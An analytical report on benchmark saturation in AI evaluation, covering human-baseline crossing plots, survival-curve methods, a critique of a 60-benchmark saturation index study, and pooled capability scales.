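Developers of closed models, which include many of the strongest, had largely moved to harder tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, a much newer collection of very difficult questions. Developers of open-source models still relied on older tests such as MMLU, which dates from 2020. We would expect this pattern if developers stop reporting a benchmark once their own models have little room to improve on it, as was the case for the leading models on MMLU.

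But the sample contains only ten open-source models, so the habits of one or two developers could account for their ranking. The same rankings would appear if open-source developers preferred benchmarks with a long history of published scores to compare against. A second year of data would be a better test because it would show whether developers stop using MMLU as their models reach the same scores. Such data may become easier to collect because the relaunched Papers With Code accepts blog posts as well as papers, according to Hugging Face's *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026).

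### Do researchers leave because a benchmark is solved?

Researchers sometimes clearly do move away from a benchmark because it has become too easy. Koch and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Researchers had come to see it as overused and too easy, so a team introduced Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, to replace it. The rankings for MMLU and MATH suggest that the developers of leading models behave similarly.

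But researchers also drop benchmarks for other reasons. The makers of a dataset may withdraw it, which *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) calls deprecation and describes as little studied. Audits have found derogatory labels in popular image datasets, for instance, a problem unrelated to how well systems score. Developers also have a reason to switch to the new problems that contests such as AIME publish every year, because a model may have seen the old ones during training. AIME 2024 was still the fifth most popular benchmark in 2025, so the switch wasn't immediate.

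Companies also change what they want their models to do. During 2025, their announcements named fewer benchmarks for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and more for agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Saturation may have contributed, since models already scored highly on many of the older tests. But a company that had started selling agents would want to report how well they performed, even if its models still had much room to improve in mathematics.

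Many benchmarks were hardly ever used, and it is unlikely that this is because they had been solved. Near-solution seems the most likely reason that leading developers stopped using popular benchmarks, but the evidence is only a few examples and data from a single year.

To tell whether researchers leave a benchmark before or after it is solved, we need its record score, its ceiling and the number of attempts on the same timeline. If attempts fall only after the headroom has nearly gone, researchers probably left because the benchmark was solved. A fall while there is still plenty of headroom has another cause. Koch and colleagues and Baack and colleagues counted uses without analysing scores. Ott and colleagues had scores but few known ceilings, and their yearly lifecycle map doesn't distinguish failed attempts from an absence of attempts. The data of Martínez-Plumed and colleagues come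 closest to what is needed, with many attempts per benchmark, but cover only popular benchmarks.

Publication dates also show only roughly when researchers worked on a benchmark. A paper may appear months after its authors have moved on, and researchers are slow to change the datasets they use. Viswanathan and colleagues found that the average dataset was about five years old when a paper used it. Researchers may therefore keep reporting results on a benchmark for years after the record stops rising. If the record stops rising in 2019 and attempts fall only in 2021, lost interest does not explain why the plateau began, though it may explain why it lasted.

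## Plots of the time taken to reach human level

Some researchers have measured how quickly models beat people on a benchmark. They draw a line at the human score and measure how long the best model score takes to cross it.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a paper on language tests, contains a much-reused plot of this kind. The paper used it to argue that models once needed decades to pass estimates of human performance but by 2021 needed only a few years on newer tests. It also introduced a website of the same name where people write questions to fool the best current model, so the test gets harder as models improve.

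The AI company Contextual AI published *Plotting Progress in AI*, an update by Kiela and three colleagues, in 2023. Our World in Data and Stanford's AI Index maintain their own versions. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) cites a similar figure in the International AI Safety Report, covering 1998 to 2024, as evidence that saturation is becoming more common. But a record score can pass human level while still far below the benchmark's ceiling.

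### The stated times

Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) puts the time taken to reach human level at about 18 years for MNIST, about six for ImageNet and about one for GLUE. Ruder's *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* gives more than 15 years for MNIST and for Switchboard, a test of transcribing conversations, and about a year for SQuAD 2.0, which added unanswerable questions to the earlier reading test. SuperGLUE came out in 2019 as a harder replacement for GLUE, but according to Contextual AI, models reached human level on it even faster.

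These figures are rough, partly because the time can be counted from different starting points. *Dynatask* (2022) dates Switchboard to 1992, but the data behind the plot begin in 1998, so its line starts at least six years after the test was introduced.

### How the scaling works

The plot has to fit tests with different scoring rules on one chart. If *s* is the first score, *h* the human score and *x* a later record, the plotted value is

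*y* = (*x* − *h*) / (*h* − *s*)

The first result gets −1 and human level gets 0. Contextual AI takes *s* from the strongest system in the benchmark's own paper. (On a test scored by error rate, the signs have to be reversed first.)

The result is sensitive to the human score. Suppose the first system scored 70 and the record is now 88. With a human baseline of 87, the plotted value is 1/17, or +0.06, so the model is above human level. With a baseline of 92, it is −4/22, or −0.18, so the model is below. If the record rises by two points a year, using the higher baseline delays the crossing date by two and a half years.

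Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* multiplies the scale by 100, so lines run from −100 to 0. It covers 12 tests, including MMLU, the programming test HumanEval and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Our World in Data last updated the page in April 2024, but the data end in 2023, so the chart does not show whether models beat a test after that year.

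The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), divides each year's best score by the human score, so 105% means that the model scored 5% higher than people. Unlike Kiela's scale, this ignores the first score on the test. If the first score was 70 and the human score is 90, a best score of 80 has closed half of the gap. That is −0.5 on Kiela's scale but 89% on the AI Index's, which looks much closer to human level.

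Readers can also easily mistake percentages of a human score for raw scores. The AI Index reports that performance on the coding test SWE-bench Verified rose to nearly 100% in 2025. That figure is presumably a percentage of the human score, since the same chapter gives the leading raw score in early 2026 as 76.8%.

### Whose score is the human score?

The human line on GPQA Diamond is 81.2%, the score of expert validators. Validators check questions while a test is being built, so their answers can affect which questions are kept. If the designers drop questions that validators got wrong, the validators' score on the rest will be higher than the score other experts would get on fresh questions.

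On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with diagrams and tables, the AI Index sets the human level at 88.6%, the score of the best human expert. As of February 2026, the leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had scored 88.2%. An average over several experts would give a lower human level, which models would have passed earlier.

Human scores also depend on working conditions. On LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents, human experts scored only 53.7% with a 15-minute limit, while the best model scored 57.7%. The experts might well have beaten the model with more time.

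AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, set its own human baselines for two private sets of science questions. People with doctorates or equivalent professional experience averaged 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. (Its text gives a range of 40–50% for biologists, which doesn't match the 38% on its chart.) Each set covers a whole discipline, including laboratory techniques that many of these people may never have used.

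The people that AI systems are compared with also differ from test to test. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that people without special skills have mostly taken tests that are easy for humans. A line for reading handwritten digits and one for graduate-level chemistry can both sit at zero on the plot, although far fewer people could reach the chemistry one.

### What a crossing means

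A system that crosses the human level on these plots has outscored a particular group of people on a particular set of questions, but it may lack the general ability the test is named after. Our World in Data, for example, labels GLUE "Language understanding" and labels HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a short scene, "Predictive reasoning". A reader who sees only those labels could easily overestimate the system's abilities.

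The Dynabench paper gives a reason to be cautious about these plots. In one common type of language test, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing would score about 33%. Models that scored over 90% on two standard tests of this kind couldn't exceed 50% on later rounds of Adversarial NLI, whose writers had set out to fool strong models.

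The score is this low partly because the writers were looking for questions that models get wrong. But Meta AI also points out that a model can do well on one of the standard tests by reading only the second sentence. This flaw in the original test would inflate scores even if nobody had written adversarial questions.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) observes that when models cross expert baselines, they do so quickly and stay above them. Any SOTA curve would show the second result, because it is a running maximum and can't fall. Only a new measurement of the human score could reverse a crossing.

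A model that passes the 38% scored by AISI's biologists may still have up to 62 points left to gain. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's o3 was the first model to pass human level, scoring 87.7% in late 2024, and the record rose to 93% during 2025.

### Is the time shrinking?

A different human baseline for MNIST would hardly explain the whole fall from 18 years to one, but the old and new tests didn't start from comparable positions.

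The time to human level depends on the size of the gap at launch as well as on the speed of progress. If record scores on two tests rise by five points a year, the test that starts 30 points below human level takes six years to reach it and the one that starts five points below takes one year. The plot scales both gaps to the same height, so the second line looks six times as steep even though progress is equally fast on both tests.

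Researchers also have better methods available when newer tests come out. When GLUE was released in 2018, its designers thought existing methods could not solve it, but new models outperformed people on it within a year. SuperGLUE's first entrants could already use those models. The time MNIST took to reach human level, by contrast, includes many years in which researchers were still developing the methods they would need.

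Other differences may make the plots understate recent progress. Researchers used to train a system on a benchmark's own training examples before testing it. After GPT-3, they began to test language models with few or no examples, which is harder, and Contextual AI suggests that this made the newer curves slightly less steep. Human baselines have also become more demanding on tests such as GPQA Diamond, and beating expert validators in a year is arguably a greater achievement than beating ordinary readers in the same time.

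The plots show a hand-picked sample of about a dozen tests, whereas Ott and colleagues found 3,765 benchmarks in their archive. Only tests with a human score can appear, and the choice among those affects how often models seem to reach human level. The AI Index plots 11 tests but leaves out two discussed in the same chapter on which models score below people. On Video-MMMU, which asks questions about educational videos, people score 74.4% and the best listed model 66%. On ClockBench, people read about 90% of analogue clocks correctly and the best model 50.6%.

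### Tests that nobody has beaten yet

A plot of the time taken to reach human level includes only tests on which a model has already beaten people, so the recent tests it includes can have only short times. Suppose models took one, two, four, six and ten years to reach human level on five tests from 2010, an average of 4.6 years, and will take the same times on five tests from 2023. By 2026, they have beaten people on only the first two of the 2023 tests, in an average of 1.5 years. The average time seems to have fallen by two-thirds, although it will be the same for both groups once all the tests have been beaten.

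In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their models, and counted a benchmark as solved if any model had reached 80%. This is a fixed threshold rather than a human score, but it raises the same problem, because many recent benchmarks are still unsolved. Models had solved 27 of the 52. Of the other 25, 15 came from 2025, eight from 2024 and two from earlier years. The model reports run to August 2025, so the benchmarks from that year had been out for eight months at most.

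At least 27% of the pre-2025 benchmarks in Deveci and Ataman's study were still unsolved, so their counts don't support their conclusion that nearly all of them had been surpassed. Ten of the unsolved benchmarks were from before 2025, and even if all 27 solved ones were too, 10 out of 37 were unsolved. They forecast that many of the remaining benchmarks would be surpassed within a year or two, which is plausible.

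Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. The usual solution is a survival curve, which here would show the share of tests still unbeaten at each age. The standard estimate, named after Kaplan and Meier, is

*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*)

The product runs over every age *tᵢ* up to *t* at which a model beat people on some test. Here *dᵢ* is the number of tests beaten at that age, and *nᵢ* is the number still unbeaten and being followed just before it. A test that remains unbeaten counts in *nᵢ* for as long as researchers have followed it, then drops out without counting as a success or a failure.

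| Test | Time followed | Human level reached? | Share still unbeaten afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | yes | 4/5 = 80% |
| B | 1.5 years | not yet | 80% |
| C | 2 years | yes | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| D | 3 years | not yet | 53% |
| E | 3 years | not yet | 53% |

A plot of completed times would show only tests A and C, with an average of 1.5 years. The survival estimate is that 53% of tests remain unbeaten after three years, so the typical time is more than three years. This estimate also takes into account that test B lasted at least 18 months.

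We could check whether the time taken to reach human level is shrinking by drawing one curve for older tests and one for newer tests, then comparing them at the same age. In the example with 2010 and 2023, both curves would be at 60% after two years, which correctly shows no change.

The method assumes that models would have reached human level on the tests we stop following at about the same rate as on the others. If researchers abandon the tests on which their models do badly, that assumption fails, and the curve will make tests look easier to beat than they are. The method also can't correct for a hand-picked sample. A fair curve would need a list of tests chosen at launch, before anyone knew which ones models would beat.

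### ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam up to 2026

Several tests launched since 2019 have not followed a steady trend towards shorter times.

| Test | Launch | Human reference | Reached? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 97% and 98%, two people | 2026 | over 6 years |
| GPQA Diamond | late 2023 | 81.2%, expert validators | late 2024 | about 1 year |
| MMMU | late 2023 | 88.6%, best expert | not by February 2026 | over 2 years |
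| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 60%, average tester | by February 2026 | under 1 year |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 100%, panels of testers | not by February 2026 | over 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 100% | depends on the software used | see below |

AI systems took longer to reach human level on ARC-AGI-1 than on ImageNet, although ARC-AGI-1 came out a decade later. The best score was still 34% in mid-2024. ARC Prize has since verified a score of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This matches the better of two people's scores, but the comparison is inexact because they worked on a different set of puzzles.

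Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. On Kiela's scale, with the 8.6% from May 2025 as the first score, that is +0.48 against the average tester and −0.17 against the panels. The test conditions also affect the score. The AI Index lists GPT-5.2 at 52.9% in its highest ordinary setting, which is below the average tester, and at 72.9% with an added refinement procedure, which is well above.

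ARC-AGI-3 replaced static puzzles with interactive environments, all of which people can solve, according to ARC Prize. The best leading model scored about 0.5% at launch in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9% the same day on a second harness, with features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. The standard result left models 37 points short of people after about six months, while the 99.9% result nearly matched human performance. ARC Prize treats the standard result as the one to compare with other models. If a plot went from 30.2% to 99.9%, the increase would reflect both a better model and a change in test conditions.

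Humanity's Last Exam came out in January 2025. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, built it from difficult questions in dozens of subjects. According to Scale Labs, nearly 1,000 experts contributed. The makers tested the questions on leading models and kept those the models got wrong, so the starting scores were close to zero. Some of those wrong answers would have been bad luck, so a new model of the same ability should score slightly higher than the models used as a filter. This may explain a little of the early rise in scores.

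Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, from the previous year's AI Index, gives the top score as 8.8%, while Understanding AI gives the best score at release as o3-mini's 13.4%. The record was 38.3% by the end of 2025, and Gemini 3.1 then raised it to 44.7%. Akhtar and colleagues found that the leading models' scores still differed by more than measurement error.

The AI Index plots no human level for this exam, and it is hard to say where one should go. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, so a mathematician who answered all of those correctly and nothing else would score 41%, slightly less than Gemini 3.1. A chemist who did the same in chemistry would score 7%. A panel with an expert for every subject might come close to the ceiling. Models passed human level at launch if it means the chemist's score, passed it in early 2026 if it means the mathematician's, and still have a long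 way to go if it means the panel's.

The questions have also changed. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, describes 2,500 questions, but the copy on Scale AI's website describes 3,000, and the 2026 AI Index gives 2,700. About 14% require a diagram or figure, so a text-only model has to skip them or take a shorter exam. In September 2026 the makers launched HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 80.2%. That is 35 points above Gemini 3.1's score on the full exam, but the two results can't go on the same curve because we don't know how much of the difference comes from the new questions.

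## Comparing the top models on 60 benchmarks

In a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Akhtar and colleagues asked whether the best models' scores on each of 60 text benchmarks differ by more than measurement error. They left out human scores because a benchmark can still separate strong models from stronger ones after a model has passed the human score. They measured score compression and classed nearly half of the benchmarks as saturated, but that share depends heavily on how their formula treats the size of a test.

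### Choosing the benchmarks

The researchers started with 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published about their models between January 2022 and November 2025. These reports named 190 benchmarks. The researchers kept those that appeared in at least five reports, used only text, had clear scoring rules and had a fairly current leaderboard with several models. The last requirement ruled out BIG-Bench, the large collection from which BIG-Bench Hard comes. They found two more candidates by searching highly cited papers, then looked for more benchmarks of scarce kinds, such as multilingual ones.

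A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's release date, number of questions, languages, answer format, authorship and known faults, along with the top five models and their scores. A second person reviewed every entry.

Most of the 60 benchmarks are tests that large companies kept reporting, whereas half of the benchmarks in the Papers With Code archive had hardly any history. The results therefore apply to popular benchmarks. They can't be used to estimate how often researchers abandon a benchmark, because a test that developers reported twice and then dropped would not have qualified for the sample.

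### From five scores to one number

The saturation index compares the best score with the fifth-best, both written as fractions between 0 and 1:

1. Take the top five scores and call the best *s*₁ and the fifth *s*₅.
2. Replace the number of questions, *n*, with an "effective" size of *n*^0.5, its square root.
3. Estimate the standard error of the gap: SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *n*^0.5].
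4. Divide the gap by its standard error: *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE.
5. Calculate the index: *S* = e^(−*R*²).

The index is 1 if the first and fifth models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows. The researchers call a value below 0.01 very low, 0.01 to 0.3 low, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 high, and 0.9 or more very high. A benchmark's index is high or very high if the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors.

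Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the best model scores 0.92 and the fifth scores 0.89. The effective size is 31.6, so the standard error is √[(0.0736 + 0.0979) / 31.6] = 0.074, or 7.4 percentage points. The gap is 3 points, so *R* is 0.41 and the index is 0.85, which counts as highly saturated.

The study compares five models because most benchmarks had results for about five to seven recent, strong models. Using fewer would make the estimate unstable, and using more would include models well behind the leaders. The second, third and fourth scores don't affect the index, so one model far ahead of four tied rivals gives the same index as five evenly spaced models covering the same range.

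### How the effective test size changes the result

Taking the square root of the number of questions treats a test with 1,000 questions as if it had about 32. Akhtar and colleagues explain that the benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, so using the full number would give a few huge tests tiny standard errors and very low values.

In the example, using all 1,000 questions cuts the standard error from 7.4 points to 1.3. *R* rises to 2.29 and the index falls from 0.85 to 0.005, so the same five scores now count as very low saturation. In general, when the full size is used, the new index is the old one raised to the power √*n*. The table shows the results for the five benchmarks that the researchers use to illustrate different levels of saturation. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench add new questions over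 time so that models can't rely on memorised answers.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth | Published index | Index with the full test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99, very high | 0.70, high |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 point | 0.92, very high | 0.14, low |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77, high | 0.0002, very low |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55, moderate | below 0.0001, very low |
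| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22, low | below 0.0001, very low |

The researchers tested how changes to their method affected the binning of all 60 benchmarks. When they used the full test size instead of its square root, only 11 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same bin. When they ignored test size altogether, 14 (23.3%) did. When they compared the top three models instead of the top five, 29 (48.3%) did.

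They emphasise that the order of the benchmarks hardly changed. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in exactly the same order, was 0.92 for the switch to the full size. They conclude that absolute values "may shift slightly", which understates a change that moves MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench down three bins each. The high correlation supports using the index to rank benchmarks by how compressed their scores are, but not to count the saturated ones, because the count depends on the bins.

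After the switch, a benchmark with at least 12 questions would stay at 0.7 or above only if its published index were above 0.9, and one with 1,000 questions would need a published index of about 0.989. Only 14 of the 60 benchmarks reach 0.9, so the number with high or very high saturation would drop from 29 to at most 14.

But the full size isn't clearly the better choice. If five equally good models take a test and their errors are independent, luck alone will separate the best score from the worst by about 1.6 standard errors on average. That gives an index of roughly 0.07, so the bins would class a true tie as low saturation. With the square root, the same tie on a test with 1,000 questions gives about 0.92, which correctly indicates high saturation.

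But because of the square root, the index can also be high when the models really differ. On a test with 1,000 questions and scores around 50%, a gap of 7.5 points still gives a high index, although five equally good models would show a gap that large by chance less than 1% of the time.

The paper's significance test treats the top models as statistically similar if *R* is below 1.96, which corresponds to any index above about 0.02. Humanity's Last Exam has an *R* of 1.23, so its leading models would count as similar, although the paper describes the exam as having strong power to separate them. The 11.4-point gap is between 1 and 1.96 of the enlarged standard errors, but it would be almost nine standard errors if they were calculated with the full test size.

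A more direct method would compare models question by question. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, which cancels out much of the noise in the difference between their scores. This method requires each model's individual answers, which a leaderboard that lists only total scores doesn't provide.

### Compression without a ceiling

Now suppose the best model on a 1,000-question test scores 0.30 and the fifth-best scores 0.27. The index is 0.93, which is very high, even if a perfect system could get every question right. For a given gap, the index falls as scores approach 100%, because the standard error gets smaller. The same three-point gap gave only 0.85 when the scores were around 0.9.

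The index has no term for the ceiling, so it doesn't match Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation, which also requires the best score to be close to the ceiling. If the score isn't close, they call the benchmark stagnated. The researchers use the best observed score in place of the ceiling, but this always equals the best score, so comparing the two can't distinguish a solved benchmark from an unsolved one.

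LiveBench has a saturation index of 0.99, although its top scores are only about 79%. The paper describes this as stagnation but still includes LiveBench among the 29 benchmarks with high or very high saturation. The researchers acknowledge that the index can be high when scores are low, and that stagnation and saturation are hard to tell apart in practice, partly because good estimates of the ceiling are rare. The count of 29 is therefore best read as the number of benchmarks on which the top models' scores are close together.

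Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, added the missing information by plotting the index against each benchmark's best score. He used the published data for coding, mathematics and question answering, and collected results for seven writing benchmarks himself. The highly compressed mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores, as expected from saturation. But two question-answering tests, Natural Questions and QuAC, and most of the writing benchmarks were highly compressed even though their top scores were well below perfect.

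Majumdar's explanation is that some tasks have a low ceiling. A request for a short story doesn't contain enough information to determine which story a particular reader will prefer, so no model can be right every time. More context, such as the reader's tastes, could reduce the disagreement but wouldn't eliminate it. Under this theory, a benchmark can be saturated even when the top models' scores are compressed around a middling value.

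The plot fits this theory but doesn't establish it. Current models may write similar stories because their developers use similar methods, and a new method might still raise the scores. Majumdar also applied the standard-error formula to writing scores, although the formula assumes an average over a fixed set of test questions, such as the share answered correctly. Akhtar and colleagues warn that judges' ratings need their own estimates of uncertainty.

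The record can keep rising while the top scores stay close together, so to diagnose a plateau we would need the dates of the records and a separate estimate of the ceiling as well as the index.

### Testing the explanations for compression

The researchers tested six hypotheses about which benchmarks become saturated soonest.

| Hypothesis | Benchmarks compared | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | 56 and 4 | no meaningful difference |
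| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 and 16 | higher rate for English, attributed to age |
| Human-written tests resist saturation better than synthetic or mixed ones | several groups | lower values for expert-written tests |
| Tests with fixed answer options saturate faster than open-ended ones | 28 and 31 | no meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used tests saturate faster | all 60 | modest rise with age |
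| Tests built from templates saturate faster | 14 and 46 | no significant difference (*p* = 0.10) |

**Age.** The index was at least 0.7 for 42.9% of benchmarks released within the previous two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. The paper says this trend is not statistically significant, but its abstract states that saturation rates increase with age, and its discussion calls age the strongest factor.

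The percentages would match, for example, 9 of 21 young benchmarks and 12 of 22 old ones. With groups of that size, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than 40% of the time.

The main evidence for an effect of age is a regression on all the recorded properties together. Age and test size had the most consistent effects, and the regression accounted for 88% of the variation in the index. However, a model with this many terms can fit 60 data points closely without capturing a general pattern. Predicting the index for benchmarks left out of the fit would be a stronger test.

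Even a reliable link with age would have several possible explanations. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers repeatedly tune their models to the same test until the scores converge, though they note that their analysis can't identify the cause. A simpler possibility is that older tests have had time to collect results from more models, which tends to bring the top scores closer together. If model scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected gap between first and fifth is about 14 points among 10 models but only about 8 among 100, even without any tuning. The paper doesn't list the number of models evaluated among the properties in its regression.

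Larger tests had lower indices. The formula includes test size, so a larger test always has a lower index if the scores stay the same. With scores of 0.92 and 0.89, the index is 0.95 for 100 questions, 0.85 for 1,000, 0.59 for 10,000 and 0.19 for 100,000. The researchers recommend larger tests partly because of their lower indices.

Test size alone doesn't entirely explain the result, because a larger test also reduces the gaps that arise from luck. If five models were equally good, their scores would be closer together on a larger test, and the index would be higher. The observed pattern therefore suggests that many large benchmarks reveal real differences between top models, but it doesn't show that these benchmarks delay a plateau in the record.

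**Private tests.** Benchmark creators often hide the questions to prevent memorisation, so a finding that this makes no difference would be important. On their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues list the protective effect of hiding questions among the myths that their study disproves. However, the comparison includes only four private benchmarks according to the latest version of the paper and eight according to the conference version.

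If two of the four private tests were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the true saturation rate among private tests would run from 7% to 93%. With four out of eight, it would run from 16% to 84%. A sample this small can't rule out that keeping questions private greatly reduces saturation, or even that it increases it. A private test could also prevent inflated scores and still have five strong models scoring close together at the top, since keeping questions secret doesn't make the models differ.

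**Answer format, templates and language.** The comparison of answer formats is better balanced because the groups are similar in size and age. It gives some reason to doubt that replacing multiple-choice questions with open ones is enough to keep the top models' scores distinguishable. The result for templates is less clear, since a *p*-value of 0.10 with only 14 templated benchmarks is weak evidence of a difference but doesn't rule one out.

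Multilingual tests had lower saturation rates than English-only ones, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months compared with 49. The researchers conclude that age largely explains the difference, but their own figures make this doubtful. The saturation rate differed by only 12 points between benchmarks under two years old and those over five, groups at least three years apart in age. If the rate rises steadily with age, a 16-month gap would account for about five points at most.

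**Popularity.** Highly cited benchmarks had higher indices, but after adjusting for age the correlation was 0.22 and no longer significant. With about 60 benchmarks, the data are compatible with any correlation from zero to about 0.45. Most of the benchmarks had to appear in at least five developers' reports to qualify, so the study includes few unpopular ones for comparison.

Tests written by experts had lower saturation indices than crowdsourced tests of comparable age. This is the paper's most encouraging result for designers, and it is plausible because experts can write questions that only the strongest models answer. But the two groups differ significantly in age, and in the regression, which includes authorship, mainly age and test size had consistent effects. Under the paper's hypothesis, synthetic tests should also saturate quickly, but the fully synthetic ones in the sample had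 low indices, perhaps because they were still new.

Benchmarks written by experts can still have poorly separated scores. The researchers class both MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond as expert-written, but MATH-500 has an index of 0.92, and the scores recorded for GPQA Diamond give 0.80. The GPQA Diamond value is based on the 564 questions listed in the paper's example data. The benchmark actually has 198 questions, which would raise its index to 0.88.

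Two-thirds of the benchmarks had documented problems, such as wrong answers or questions that had leaked into training data. These benchmarks were saturated more often, but they were also 21 months older on average. The faults may have raised models' scores, or people may have had more time to find faults in the older benchmarks. Faults can also lower the highest score a model can reach, as with the tests in SWE-bench Verified that reject correct solutions.

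The evidence on how to prevent saturation is therefore weaker than the recommendations imply. Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to update their tests regularly, yet LiveBench, which does this, has one of the highest indices among the published examples. They also cite Dynabench and BIG-Bench as designs that resist saturation, but neither is among the 60 benchmarks they measured. Regular updates may still be worthwhile because they limit memorisation, but the study doesn't show that they keep the top models' scores distinguishable.

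### What one snapshot misses

All of these results use one set of top-five scores per benchmark, so they can't distinguish genuine saturation from a temporary plateau. The researchers say future work should follow leaderboards over time to make that distinction. On their conference slides, they give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation that ended after a breakthrough.

GPQA Diamond shows how quickly the index can change. The five scores in the paper range from 82.9% to 87.7%. By the end of 2025, the record had risen to 93%. If we add only that result, the fifth-best score becomes 83.4%, the gap doubles to 9.6 points and the index falls from 0.88 to 0.53. This addition moves the benchmark from high to moderate saturation, although it now has less headroom. If four more models reach 93%, the index will rise to its maximum of 1.

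The index can therefore rise and fall repeatedly as one company moves ahead and others catch up. A single high value might come shortly before a new record, so several high values in a row, with new models still entering, would be much better evidence that a benchmark no longer distinguishes the top models.

Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that leaderboard quality also limits their study. Some benchmarks have several leaderboards with different test settings, and many leaderboards omit recent models. They chose among leaderboards based on how visible each one was, how recent its results were and whether anyone had verified them. If a leaderboard stopped adding models in 2024, its top five may have similar scores because better models are missing.

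The index also fits some of the 60 benchmarks poorly. On Arena-Hard, for instance, a language model judges which of two answers is better, so the standard error for a share of correct answers doesn't capture all the uncertainty. The choice of judge can also affect the scores.

The researchers have proposed a version of the index that would update as new results arrive. It would no longer rely on a single date, but it would still depend on the same incomplete leaderboards.

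### Reuse and follow-up work

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have replicated the study independently. The data and code are public, and Majumdar's plot shows that others can reuse them. But a replication would need to collect the scores again and check the ratings against question-level results.

*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), a paper on multiple-choice tests, objects that comparing models on a leaderboard doesn't reveal the causes of saturation within a dataset. It cites earlier research in which models sometimes picked the right option without seeing the question. High scores on such a test would come partly from clues in the answer options, but the index would have the same value if the models had mastered the subject.

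*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines whether a test can still be informative when every model answers correctly. The study used transcripts, the full records of how models worked through problems in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. To simulate saturation, the researchers selected questions that the three best models from an earlier half-year had all answered correctly. They then used only the correct solutions of newer models to try to predict how well those models would do on the harder questions.

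The best method had a language model compare pairs of transcripts. Across 16 newer models, its average squared error was about a fifth that of a baseline that used only the saturated scores. Simpler features, such as transcript length, did not predict ability significantly better than the baseline. The comparison somewhat overstates the best method's advantage, because the baseline assigned every new model the average ability of the older ones. Newer models are usually better, so extending the recent trend would have given a stronger baseline.

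Over the five half-years from early 2024 to early 2026, the method did no better than the baseline in four of ten tests in mathematics and science, including the latest one in mathematics. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which worked through problems in a new way. Hiding the models' reasoning increased the error about threefold or more in coding, cybersecurity and science, which limits the method's use on commercial models whose developers don't release that reasoning.

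Even so, the result suggests that models with identical scores on easy questions can differ measurably in ability. So a curve that flattens because the leading models get nearly everything right is poor evidence that the models have stopped improving.

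## Pooling benchmarks to test for a general slowdown

A flat curve on one benchmark can't show whether AI progress in general has slowed, and Epoch AI finds that single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Averaging the raw scores of many benchmarks doesn't help much, because adding a hard new test lowers the average and saturated tests can no longer raise it.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, instead uses all the scores together to estimate how capable each model is and how difficult each test is. Epoch uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

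### Putting models and tests on one scale

The method predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability a model needs to score 50%. The slope *α* sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. This is the same logistic curve that researchers fit to single benchmarks, but with capability in place of time. The formula contains no dates, so it doesn't assume that models improve steadily.

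The table applies it to four invented models and two tests with a slope of 1.

| Model | Capability | Old test (difficulty 0) | New test (difficulty 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| B | 3 | 95% | 27% |
| C | 4 | 98% | 50% |
| D | 5 | 99% | 73% |

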